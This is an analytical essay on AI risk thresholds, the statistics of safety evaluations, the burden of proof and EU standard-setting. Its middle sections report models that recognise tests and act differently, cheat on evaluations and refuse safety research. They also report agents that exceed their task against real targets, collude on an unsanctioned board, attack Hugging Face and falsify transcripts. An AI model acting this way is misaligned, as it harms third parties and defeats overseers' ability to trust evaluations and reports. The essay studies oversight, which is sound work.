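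1/100,000 ÷ N²

An accident that kills ten times as many people must therefore be 100 times less likely. The limit for 1,000 deaths is one in a billion. The same formula gives one in a million billion for a million deaths, though the regulator had much smaller accidents in mind.

| Rule | 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths | One in a million chance of a million deaths | Which is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
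| Expected deaths a year | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Deaths to the power of 1.2, times probability | 4 | 16 | The larger accident |
| Dutch formula | A million times over the limit | A billion times over the limit | The larger accident |
| Chance of at least one accident in a century | About 10 per cent | About 0.01 per cent | The smaller accident |

Some of the disagreement is factual. A million deaths might overwhelm hospitals and food supplies, and so do more than 1,000 times the damage of a thousand deaths. Researchers can study whether this is likely. But once all the victims are counted, how much extra weight to give a disaster is a value choice. Someone who thinks mainly about what people alive today will experience could reasonably worry more about the smaller accident.

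Existing regulators have not agreed on an acceptable level of risk. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of different industries and countries in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. An AI regulator who wanted to copy another industry's limit would have to choose among limits that differ by a factor of up to 100,000.

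### Marginal risk

Many AI companies judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to some baseline. This makes sense for dangers that existed before AI, since a company should not be held responsible for every cyberattack in the world. But the result depends on the baseline. Suppose the yearly chance of a major attack on a power grid would be 1 per cent without AI, is 1.8 per cent with the models already on sale, and would be 2 per cent with a new model. The new model would add 0.2 percentage points to the current risk, but the total would be a full point above the risk without AI. If the limit is half a point, the company passes when its baseline is the current market and fails when its baseline is a world without AI.

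Baselines that move with the market also let risk build up. If five companies in turn each add 0.4 percentage points to the chance of an attack, it rises from 1 per cent to 3, even though each company stays within the half-point limit. Ziosi and colleagues describe this as a "boiling frog" dynamic. They found that developers use several baselines, including human performance, earlier states of the world, the company's own last model and competitors' models. European transport regulators also require a new system to be at least as safe as the old one. This rule works better for railways than for AI, because the old railway system changes slowly and has a long accident record.

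*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) documents that several companies' criteria take competitors into account. Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. In a since-replaced version of its policy, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without them, though it would then also press the US government to regulate.

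In their defence, the companies can reasonably argue that holding back a model prevents little harm if people can already download an equally capable one, and that a strict company may lose customers to a careless one. But each company can make this argument about all the others. Only an authority over the whole market can limit the total risk, as a carbon budget limits total emissions, and it would then have to divide the permitted risk among companies.

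### What companies have written down

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. All 12 scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and none stated its tolerance as the severity of a harm multiplied by its probability.

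OpenAI and xAI have put numbers on severe harm but have not said what probability of such harm they would accept. OpenAI considers harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's figures are more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Google DeepMind declined to set acceptance criteria for its thresholds for misaligned models because it considered those thresholds exploratory.

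The researchers also checked whether companies had consulted the public or sought regulators' guidance on how much risk to tolerate. Eleven of the 12 scored zero, including Amazon, for which the assessors found "no evidence" of either. Google DeepMind scored 10 per cent for mentioning outside research and information from industry forums, though this is not really public consultation.

These scores measure only what companies publish, and a company might do more than that. The assessors based their benchmark on a framework that one of them had helped to write, and another team might have scored vague passages differently. Still, anyone can check whether a document contains a probability. Even a company that combined the best practices of all 12 would score only 23 per cent on setting a risk tolerance, against 75 per cent on risk governance, which includes board oversight and audits. Stelling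 and her co-authors suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from banks and power stations, but that methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet.

That explains why companies cannot measure the risk well, but not why they don't say how much risk they would accept. A company could commit to a limit of one in a million before it knew how to test whether a model met that limit. It may have a legal reason not to. California can fine developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks, so a precise promise is riskier than a vague one. An earlier Google DeepMind framework gave a doubling in the speed of AI progress as an example for one threshold, and the next version replaced this with "substantially accelerating".

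Most frameworks also judge each risk separately. Ziosi and colleagues list deciding whether a model's total risk is acceptable as an open problem, since deaths, economic losses and violations of rights have no common unit. In some industries, a company may accept more of one risk if it reduces another by at least as much. It is unclear whether an AI company could offset a higher risk of biological attack with better defences against hackers, especially if the people who benefit are not those facing the higher risk. Ziosi and colleagues also list how to tie acceptance criteria to actual harms as an open problem. They name developers, standards bodies, researchers and affected members of the public to work on this problem, but not regulators or legislators.

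### Forecasts of catastrophe

Experts disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject specialists and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. The median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. The institute later had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spend eight weeks discussing their reasons. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent.

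A larger survey, by Katja Grace and colleagues in late 2023, covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. The median rose to 10 per cent when the question specified that the cause would be people's inability to control AI. These estimates are evidently imprecise, because the second event is one way for the first to happen and so cannot be more likely.

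All these forecasts are also several years old. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, which is a reason to give their low estimates of danger less weight, though they could still be right about extinction.

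Better forecasts would not produce a threshold, because they estimate how large a risk is, not how much of it people should accept. If society would accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a catastrophe this century, every median above is too high, including the sceptics', so the dispute about probability makes no difference. The dispute would matter if the limit were 1 in 100, because the sceptics and superforecasters would then find the risk acceptable and the specialists would not. The forecasts also cover AI as a whole, so they are little help in deciding whether a company should release a particular model.

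### Surveys of tolerable risk

Pollsters usually ask people whether they worry about AI or want it regulated, not how much risk they would tolerate. Researchers have measured tolerable risk for self-driving cars. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu gave 499 people scenarios with different rates of traffic deaths and asked whether they would accept each one. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human drivers to be equally acceptable. The risk of self-driving cars had to be about one hundredth of the existing risk on the roads for half the respondents to find it broadly acceptable.

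This is evidence that people hold machines to a higher standard than they hold other people. But the same survey supports either a factor of four or a factor of 100, depending on whether the aim is a risk people will tolerate or one they hardly mind. Driving is also familiar, with known benefits and a long record of accidents, so respondents had some idea of what they were comparing, which would not be true of an AI-designed pandemic.

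Polls about advanced AI get stricter but vaguer answers. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults. It reported that 64 per cent thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5 per cent wanted it developed as fast as possible. The result shows that many people want developers to carry the burden of proof. It does not establish how much risk is acceptable, because respondents did not have to say what would count as proof, and complete proof is impossible, as Weinberg noted of radiation.

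Polls have more general weaknesses as a source of thresholds. Respondents rarely learn the downsides of a stricter limit, such as delayed medicines, and a majority can be content with a risk that falls mainly on other people. Koessler and colleagues list three trade-offs behind any acceptable level of risk: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to balance wrongly stopping safe models against wrongly releasing dangerous ones. A poll can inform all three, but someone still has to combine the answers into a number.

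### Who should set the limit

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts mostly don't want companies to decide alone. The team, from the OECD, Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI, invited 379 people in autumn 2024, and 166 took part. Most invitees were members of the OECD's network of AI policy experts, and the rest were AI researchers. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

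| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies now, governments later | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

Participants wanted academics to contribute (1.43) more than the people most affected by the risks (1.04) or the general public (0.66). This ranking is not surprising, since about a quarter of those who gave their occupation were academics. Participants moderately supported basing risk thresholds on expert opinion (0.63), other industries' limits (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). On average, they were neutral about inferring limits from the risks people take in everyday life (−0.02) and about barring a company from deploying any system that exceeds a risk threshold (0.00).

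Schuett and colleagues call their results suggestive rather than authoritative. Only about 127 people answered the question about who should set thresholds, and the researchers acknowledge that the questionnaire may have implied that thresholds are desirable. The survey also predates the EU's Code and the US state laws. Its clearest finding is that experts distrust companies as sole judges. They strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay below a limit (1.44).

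Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate body to set risk thresholds, because a company that releases a dangerous model gets the revenue while other people bear much of the risk. In aviation, the US regulator, not the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. The best argument for leaving the decision to AI developers is that they understand their models, can revise a criterion within weeks, and until recently were the only ones proposing criteria. Koessler and colleagues do encourage companies to start experimenting with risk thresholds.

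Regulators answer to voters only indirectly, however, and a law that only mentions "acceptable risk" gives them little guidance. A minister could instead propose the limit and ask Parliament to vote on it, as ministers do with Britain's carbon budgets. The minister could still take advice from companies and scientists without passing the responsibility to them.

Legislatures could set the acceptable level of risk, and voters would then know who was responsible for it. But statutes are slow to change, and legislators can settle on a number without publishing any reason for it, as they did with the casualty figures in the American laws.

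### Citizens' panels

A citizens' panel gives members of the public time to study a question before they answer it. Organisers usually invite thousands of randomly chosen households, then draw lots among the volunteers so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, education and region. Members hear from experts and campaigners, question them, discuss the issue in small groups and vote on recommendations. In 2019, six House of Commons committees commissioned a climate assembly of about 110 people, which met over six weekends in 2020. Belgium held a panel on AI in 2024, whose 60 members met over three weekends.

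This method addresses the main weakness of polls, because panel members learn about the trade-offs of each option. Some participants in the survey by Schuett and colleagues doubted that the public has enough technical knowledge to contribute. That is a good reason not to ask a panel how likely a model is to help a terrorist. The concern applies much less to whether a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster is worth getting new medicines sooner, since experts have no special knowledge of how to answer that question.

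Whoever chooses a panel's witnesses and writes its briefing can influence the result. A 60-member panel's vote can also differ from the public's view by about 13 percentage points through chance alone. Nobody can vote the members out, and governments can ignore their proposals. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 150-member climate convention "without filter", then rejected or weakened many of them. Panels are therefore better suited to advising a minister or parliament than to replacing them.

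### Letting experts propose the figure

There is still a good case for letting experts draft the limit first. A minister who asks the public for a number without suggesting one will probably get answers like "zero" or "as safe as possible". Experts can propose figures that are consistent across different dangers and that somebody can test a model against. They can also work out what each figure implies. Reactor specialists did this for American regulators in 1980, and Britain's climate advisers do it for every carbon budget.

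The first number proposed may end up as the final limit, as happened with the 0.1 per cent in the American nuclear safety goals. Experts can reduce this problem by proposing several limits, giving the reasons for each, and leaving the choice to somebody else. They should also tell the minister who will approve the limit how much total risk it allows. Even with a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for each model, the yearly chance of a disaster could reach 1 in 2,000 if companies had 50 such models in use and the risks were independent. Over a decade, that is about 1 in 200.

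## The standard for an adequate AI safety evaluation

A limit on risk protects people only if someone can tell whether a model stays within it. Most of the evidence comes from model evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it tends to behave. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether the leading developers' safety claims are accurate. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors, but auditors need a standard for deciding when a test is good enough.

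### One evaluation from start to finish

AI companies use models to help with their own safety research. A model that secretly sabotaged that work could make later models less safe, and the damage might be hard to detect. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) describes how Britain's AISI tested four models for such sabotage. The researchers gave each model the role of a coding assistant inside an AI company and confirmed no cases of sabotage.

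Researchers can show that sabotage is possible, but choosing to test for it before other dangers is a value judgement. Developers mostly make that choice in their safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the frameworks set thresholds for abilities such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and automating AI research. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, covers much the same dangers. A model can't fail a test that nobody runs, so these lists largely determine which dangers could delay a release.

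Building the test takes skill because the simulated company has to resemble a real one closely enough for the model to act as it would at work. Realism can also put outsiders at risk. In July 2026 AISI gave agents internet access during a cybersecurity test, since a real attacker would have it too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made before resuming most of its testing in late September, including live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. A sealed test is safer but shows less about what an attacker could do with the internet, and AISI had made that trade-off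 on behalf of people who had no part in the test.

Evaluators then have to draw out everything the model can do, which they call elicitation. They switch off safeguards, improve the instructions, add tools and let the model work for longer. In AISI's simulated network attack, for example, a tester who had stopped at 10 million tokens would have reported that the model was harmless. A model may also underperform on purpose. Engineers know how to get more out of a model, but how long they should keep trying depends on how determined an attacker they assume and how bad it would be to miss a capability.

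Scoring an evaluation requires judgment. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A model that exploits a flaw in a task can appear to have an ability it lacks. But in a hacking test, finding an unplanned way in may be the ability that worries people, so somebody has to decide what the score is meant to measure. The sabotage study raised a different problem, because two Claude models frequently refused to engage with the safety research. Staff can see an open refusal, so it isn't sabotage, but they still lose the help they wanted. If evaluators leave refusals out of the total, they have fewer runs left and can conclude less from them.

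The last task is to infer how the model will behave in use. AISI later ran an improved version of the sabotage test on newer Claude models, including Claude Mythos Preview. It acknowledged that the test covered a limited range of scenarios and that models may recognise when they are being tested. Both problems affect what can be concluded from finding no sabotage.

### What 1,000 clean runs establish

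Suppose that a model fails with probability p in each run, and that the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. To find how high the failure rate could plausibly be, evaluators look for the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5 per cent of the time. For 1,000 runs:

(1 − p)^1,000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.003

We can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the model fails in no more than about 0.3 per cent of runs. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of runs. If customers gave the model a million similar tasks a day, it could still fail 3,000 times a day without contradicting the test.

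The same formula gives the number of clean runs that evaluators need for any tolerated failure rate and level of confidence:

| Tolerated failure rate | 90 per cent confidence | 95 per cent confidence | 99 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 23,000 | about 30,000 | about 46,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 2.3 million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

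Statisticians can fill in this table, but they cannot choose which cell should be the standard. Going from 90 to 99 per cent confidence only doubles the number of runs, while a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many. At an invented price of $10 a run, checking for one failure in a million at 95 per cent confidence would cost $30 million. Weinberg's mice posed the same difficulty, and for the worst dangers there may be no affordable test that settles the question.

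The runs also have to be independent, and often they aren't. If evaluators write 50 scenarios and repeat each one 20 times, they have 1,000 runs. But if the model does the same thing every time it meets a given scenario, they have only 50 independent observations, and the upper bound rises from 0.3 to about 6 per cent. Readers of an evaluation report therefore need to know the number of scenarios as well as the number of runs.

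Evaluators can detect a common failure with far fewer runs. Mythos 5 failed in nine of 43 runs, or 21 per cent, and its true failure rate in that test was probably between 10 and 35 per cent. An evaluator who stopped after ten runs would still have had about a one in ten chance of seeing no failures.

### Models that recognise a test

This arithmetic assumes that the model behaves in use as it does in the test. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's finding that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases in a test before release. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning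 that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

Suppose a model always behaves well when it suspects a test, and it suspected one in all but 40 of 1,000 clean runs. Only those 40 runs would then be evidence of how it behaves unobserved. They give an upper bound of about 7 per cent, more than 20 times the original figure. If the model suspected a test in every run, the evaluation would give no bound.

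That is the worst case, because a model can wonder whether it is in a test and still act as it would have otherwise. The 96 per cent figure measures only how often the thought occurred. Anthropic has tried to measure something closer to how often it made a difference. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company examined signals inside the model and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32 per cent for Claude Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed, or even in which direction.

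Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers went back over the July incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the newer models had realised they were being tested. If training explains the improvement, the newer models really are safer, but if they had recognised the test, they may only be harder to evaluate.

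Further research could settle much of this. Evaluators with access to a model's internal workings can try to suppress its awareness of being tested and see whether it then behaves worse. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models, argues that outside evaluators need such access because a deceptive model could otherwise appear harmless in tests and act differently afterwards. Apollo has an interest in getting more access, but its argument seems right, because an evaluator who sees only what a model writes can't tell a well-behaved model from one that behaves well only when it spots a test.

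Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created AISI's July test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The paper recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence even when a model believes that nothing is real. Bad behaviour should therefore count in full, even though good behaviour in a recognised test counts for little. A developer might find this unfair, but the argument from inductive risk is that trusting an unsafe model does more harm than distrusting a safe one. An agent in real use could also wrongly decide that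 its victims are simulated.

### Who has to prove what

Evaluations often have a range of possible results that would prove neither safety nor danger. Suppose that a law tolerates a failure rate of 0.1 per cent and requires 95 per cent confidence, and that evaluators run the model 1,000 times. If the developer has to show that the model meets the limit, even zero failures will not be enough, because the upper confidence bound on the failure rate would still be about 0.3 per cent. If the regulator has to show that the model exceeds the limit, it needs at least four failures, since a model exactly at the limit would produce three or more about 8 per cent of the time. Whichever side has the burden of proof therefore loses if there are three failures or fewer.

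The case for making developers prove safety is strong, because they have the model, the money to test it and the revenue from releasing it. A regulator that had to prove danger would also depend on evidence that the developer holds. But no feasible number of test runs is enough to rule out a very rare catastrophe, so a strict burden of proof amounts to a ban. Some people would welcome a ban, but a legislature should then vote for one openly instead of leaving evaluators to impose it through the confidence level they require.

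Releasing a model in stages can soften the choice. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that tests before release are still necessary but can't be the main form of control. It recommends gradual deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. A thousand early customers would provide evidence from real conditions, which no simulation can. Staged release suits failures that are frequent and reversible, but is much less suitable for a model that might help someone release a pathogen, because the first failure could be disastrous.

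In Britain, nobody formally has the burden of proof. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. Citing the Financial Times, Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the gaps the committee saw in British rules. The list begins with defining the harms and the acceptable risks, and also includes powers of access, independent verification and safety evidence before release.

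### How much room the EU Code leaves

The EU's Code of Practice gives a company that signs its safety chapter the initial responsibility for justifying its conclusion that a model is safe enough. According to AI Frontiers, the company must use "state-of-the-art model evaluations" and have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" run some tests in addition to its own. It must also estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but may do so in words instead of numbers.

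The Code sets no number of runs, failure rate or level of confidence. One company could report 100 clean runs and another 10,000, and both could call their methods state of the art. The phrase has an advantage over a fixed number, because it becomes more demanding as methods improve. Apollo Research describes deeper access as a condition of state-of-the-art assurance. If the AI Office came to agree, companies might have to give outsiders access to the internals of their models, even if the text of the Code stayed the same. That would probably improve safety, but it would also be a large new duty created by a shift in professional opinion.

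AI Frontiers also notes that models used only inside a company fall outside the Code, because the AI Act regulates models on the EU market. In 2026 an internal model caused the best-documented failure of an evaluation so far.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a large cybersecurity evaluation in which the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. OpenAI later let three outside researchers investigate what went wrong, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both non-profits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation scored them, more than stealing the answers. Most of the activity came from an unreleased model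 that OpenAI describes as highly persistent.

The findings affect nearly every part of an evaluation. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually the ones given those tasks. The agents shared information, so their runs were not independent and the scores could not show what one agent can do alone. They also aimed to get past a check on their work that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put in place. About 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined contained falsified material. The falsifications were small, and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that they were easy to notice and that deceiving people rarely seemed to be the agents' goal. Even small falsifications matter, though, because evaluators usually treat the record of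 a run as the one thing they can rely on.

The investigators had unusually good access in some ways. OpenAI gave them more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts and invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data. They spent six days on the premises in all. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

But OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. It chose the dates covered and could redact anything that wasn't already public. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went and whether the planned fixes were adequate, which are probably the questions a regulator would ask first. METR states that, except where noted in its report, the redactions removed nothing that mattered to its conclusions.

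METR's staff knew that a harsh report could discourage other companies from inviting investigators. They write that this affected some of their judgments during drafting and editing, although they stand by the conclusions. An investigator who needs an invitation will always face this problem, however honest they are. A reader who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the version posted on the web forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for the terms. The reader wanted investigators to have access like that of the US agency that investigates plane crashes, by law if companies won't grant it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full inquiry needs to establish, among other things, whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the company's remedies would work,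 which METR expects to take weeks or months.

### Evaluators inside companies

The European Commission's *Call for participants* defines embedded evaluation as giving qualified outside evaluators employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. Anthropic announced such an arrangement for six METR staff in October 2026, and OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two others in November. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

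An embedded evaluator can learn things that no outside test would show, such as whether staff ignored a warning. But the evaluator also works closely with the people under assessment and may hope to join the company, which could bias the evaluation. Companies have a fair reason to want some redactions, since a report on a model's weaknesses could help an attacker or a competitor. The presence of redactions matters less than whether readers can tell that something is missing and whether it would have changed the conclusion. METR's statement about redactions is a simple way to tell them, and other evaluators could copy it.

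The AI Office will hold an online workshop on these arrangements in January 2027. In its call, published on 27 November, the office asks what qualifications evaluators need, who should grade them, how long a provider may delay a report and on what grounds. It also raises the possibility of cooling-off periods and rotating individual evaluators. The office is asking the same experts what access is needed to detect a hidden failure, which takes technical experience to know, and how much secrecy a company may keep when the public bears the risk, which is a value choice.

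The Office will select participants by their written proposals and particularly welcomes people who have done embedded evaluations, plan to do them or have published ideas about them. These people know the most about the work, but they would also get more of it and would benefit from qualification rules that fit their own organisations. The Office could correct for this by publishing the proposals with their authors' names and funding.

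### Best practice without a mandate

AISI is trying to shape the standard without imposing it. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, followed the prime minister's promise to work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems. The paper argues that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, especially for dangers that arise while a model is still in development. AISI proposes to work with developers and others on practices that "could later inform formal technical standards", and says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements".

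The disclaimer is accurate for a body that cannot compel anyone, and it may help to keep companies talking. It also formally leaves the value choices to those who should make them. But voluntary advice can later become binding. American workplace regulators turned a private association's exposure limits into law, and the EU Code already obliges signatories to follow the state of the art. AISI belongs to an international network of government evaluators that finished its first guidance on best practice in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The EU is also a member. If the AI Office used such guidance to judge whether a company's tests were good enough, technical staff from nine national governments and EU officials would have helped to set a European legal duty without any parliament voting on how many clean runs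 are enough.

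## AI rules written by standards committees and companies

The EU's AI Act already gives European standards bodies influence over AI safety rules. Companies that sell high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers, have to manage risks, check their training data, keep records and let people oversee the system. The European Parliament and the member states wrote these duties in general terms and left the detail to the standards bodies. The US Congress has passed no comparable law. In September 2026 President Trump and six companies agreed on a one-page list of safeguards, and the companies will fill in most of the detail themselves.

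### From a request to a presumption of compliance

A harmonised standard starts with a formal request from the European Commission, which the member states vote on. In May 2023 the Commission sent one for the AI Act to CEN and CENELEC, two private associations whose members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. It asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, by the end of April 2025.

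CEN and CENELEC gave the work to their joint AI committee, JTC 21. National bodies nominate experts, who write drafts in working groups. The national bodies then collect public comments on each draft, usually over 12 weeks, and vote on it. After the committee has dealt with the comments, the national bodies normally vote again. Larger countries' votes count for more, and only bodies from the EU and the European Economic Area may decide on standards that the Commission requested.

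The Commission then checks the text against its request and the Act, much as American nuclear regulators review each edition of the engineers' code. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Systems built to the standard are then presumed to comply, though a company may show compliance in another way. Most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance, as Orwat and colleagues note, so many systems will reach the market without an outsider checking how the company applied the standard.

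An expert who wants to join the committee needs a national body's nomination and, in practice, an employer willing to pay for them to attend many meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 members in early 2025 and found that more than half worked for companies or consultancies. American firms take part through their European offices. The EU funds organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment, but they can only comment, not vote. Academics also take part, but nobody selects them to balance the committee.

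### Late standards and a postponed law

The committee missed its deadline by a wide margin. It did not put a draft out for public comment until October 2025, when it released one on quality management. One reason for the delay was that the Commission requested the standards more than a year before the Act was final, so the experts were working from a text that kept changing. They had also hoped to reuse international standards, but the Act protects the people a system affects, and those standards mostly help an organisation manage risks to itself, such as lost money or a damaged reputation. Members also disagreed about how specific the standards should be, and because the committee works by consensus, it had to deal with each serious objection.

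In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to finish their AI standards by the end of 2026. A small group would complete the most delayed drafts, and a standard that passed its first vote could skip the second. Skipping the second vote saves months, but national standards bodies can then no longer reject changes the committee makes after public comment.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Its proposal tied the start date to the availability of standards. The duties for stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, would have applied six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or similar guidance were available, and in December 2027 at the latest. Parliament and the member states replaced this with fixed dates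 in the final amendment, which came into force on 27 July 2026. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as lifts and medical devices.

There was a reasonable case for a delay, because a small company can hardly prepare for a duty when nobody has told it what will count as compliance. But people whom a faulty system turns down for a job or a loan have to wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection. Elected legislators weighed these concerns against each other, as they should. They also fixed the dates, so that the law's start no longer depended on how fast the committee worked. That mattered because some of the committee's members work for companies that benefit from delay. However, the committee was already so late that the legislators had few good options.

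### Who judges a risk acceptable

Article 9 of the Act requires a provider to reduce a high-risk system's risks until what remains "is judged to be acceptable", but it does not specify who makes that judgement. While the Act was still being negotiated, Fraser (2023) summarised work on this problem with the legal scholar José-Miguel Bello y Villarino in *Acceptable Risks in Europe’s Proposed AI Act*. At that point, the Commission wanted companies to reduce risks "as far as possible", and Parliament wanted to add a test of what was reasonable.

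Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred Parliament's approach, partly because of experience with medical devices. The Commission had insisted that device manufacturers reduce risks as far as possible, without regard to economic considerations. Since a manufacturer can always add another safeguard, companies did not know when they had done enough. The rule seemed to encourage them to hide their weighing of costs and benefits rather than abandon it. The final Act requires risks to be reduced as far as "technically feasible", which still leaves out cost.

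Such a strict rule gives standards more influence. Fraser describes them as a pressure valve, because a company that has met the state of the art described in the standards can say it has done everything possible. In practice, the standards committee therefore decides how much risk remains. Fraser doubts that standards bodies, or the large companies whose practices define the state of the art, have the human rights expertise or political legitimacy to decide this.

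Orwat and colleagues list the choices that somebody has to make before a company can apply the Act to fundamental rights, including which concept of a right to use, how to measure it, how to balance it against other rights and how much risk to accept. Existing law gives drafters limited help with these choices. Legislators wrote much of discrimination and data protection law for judges, who look at one case after the harm has happened, and it is hard to turn such law into a general test that a developer can run beforehand.

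A hiring tool shows the difficulty. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. A tool that picks exactly those 80 people treats equally qualified applicants alike. But the women's selection rate is only 60 per cent of the men's, and under a rule of thumb that American agencies adopted in 1978, anything below 80 per cent suggests discrimination. A tool that picks 40 of each passes that test but has to reject ten qualified men and accept ten unqualified women. Statisticians can calculate the effects of each option, and researchers can check whether the measure of "qualified" reflects past bias. Whoever writes the standard still has to choose a measure of fairness, or let each company choose its own.

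Supporters of the system can point to the committee's expertise. Engineers know which measures a developer can calculate and which ones work for a hiring tool but make no sense for a medical scanner. A legislature that wrote one formula into the Act could need years to correct it. Consensus also gives some protection, because in standardisation it requires more than a bare majority. No important group can still firmly oppose a substantial part of the text. The Commission told CEN and CENELEC to involve civil society and gather expertise on fundamental rights. It can refuse to publish a reference to a weak standard, and can write its own common specifications if the standards neglect those rights.

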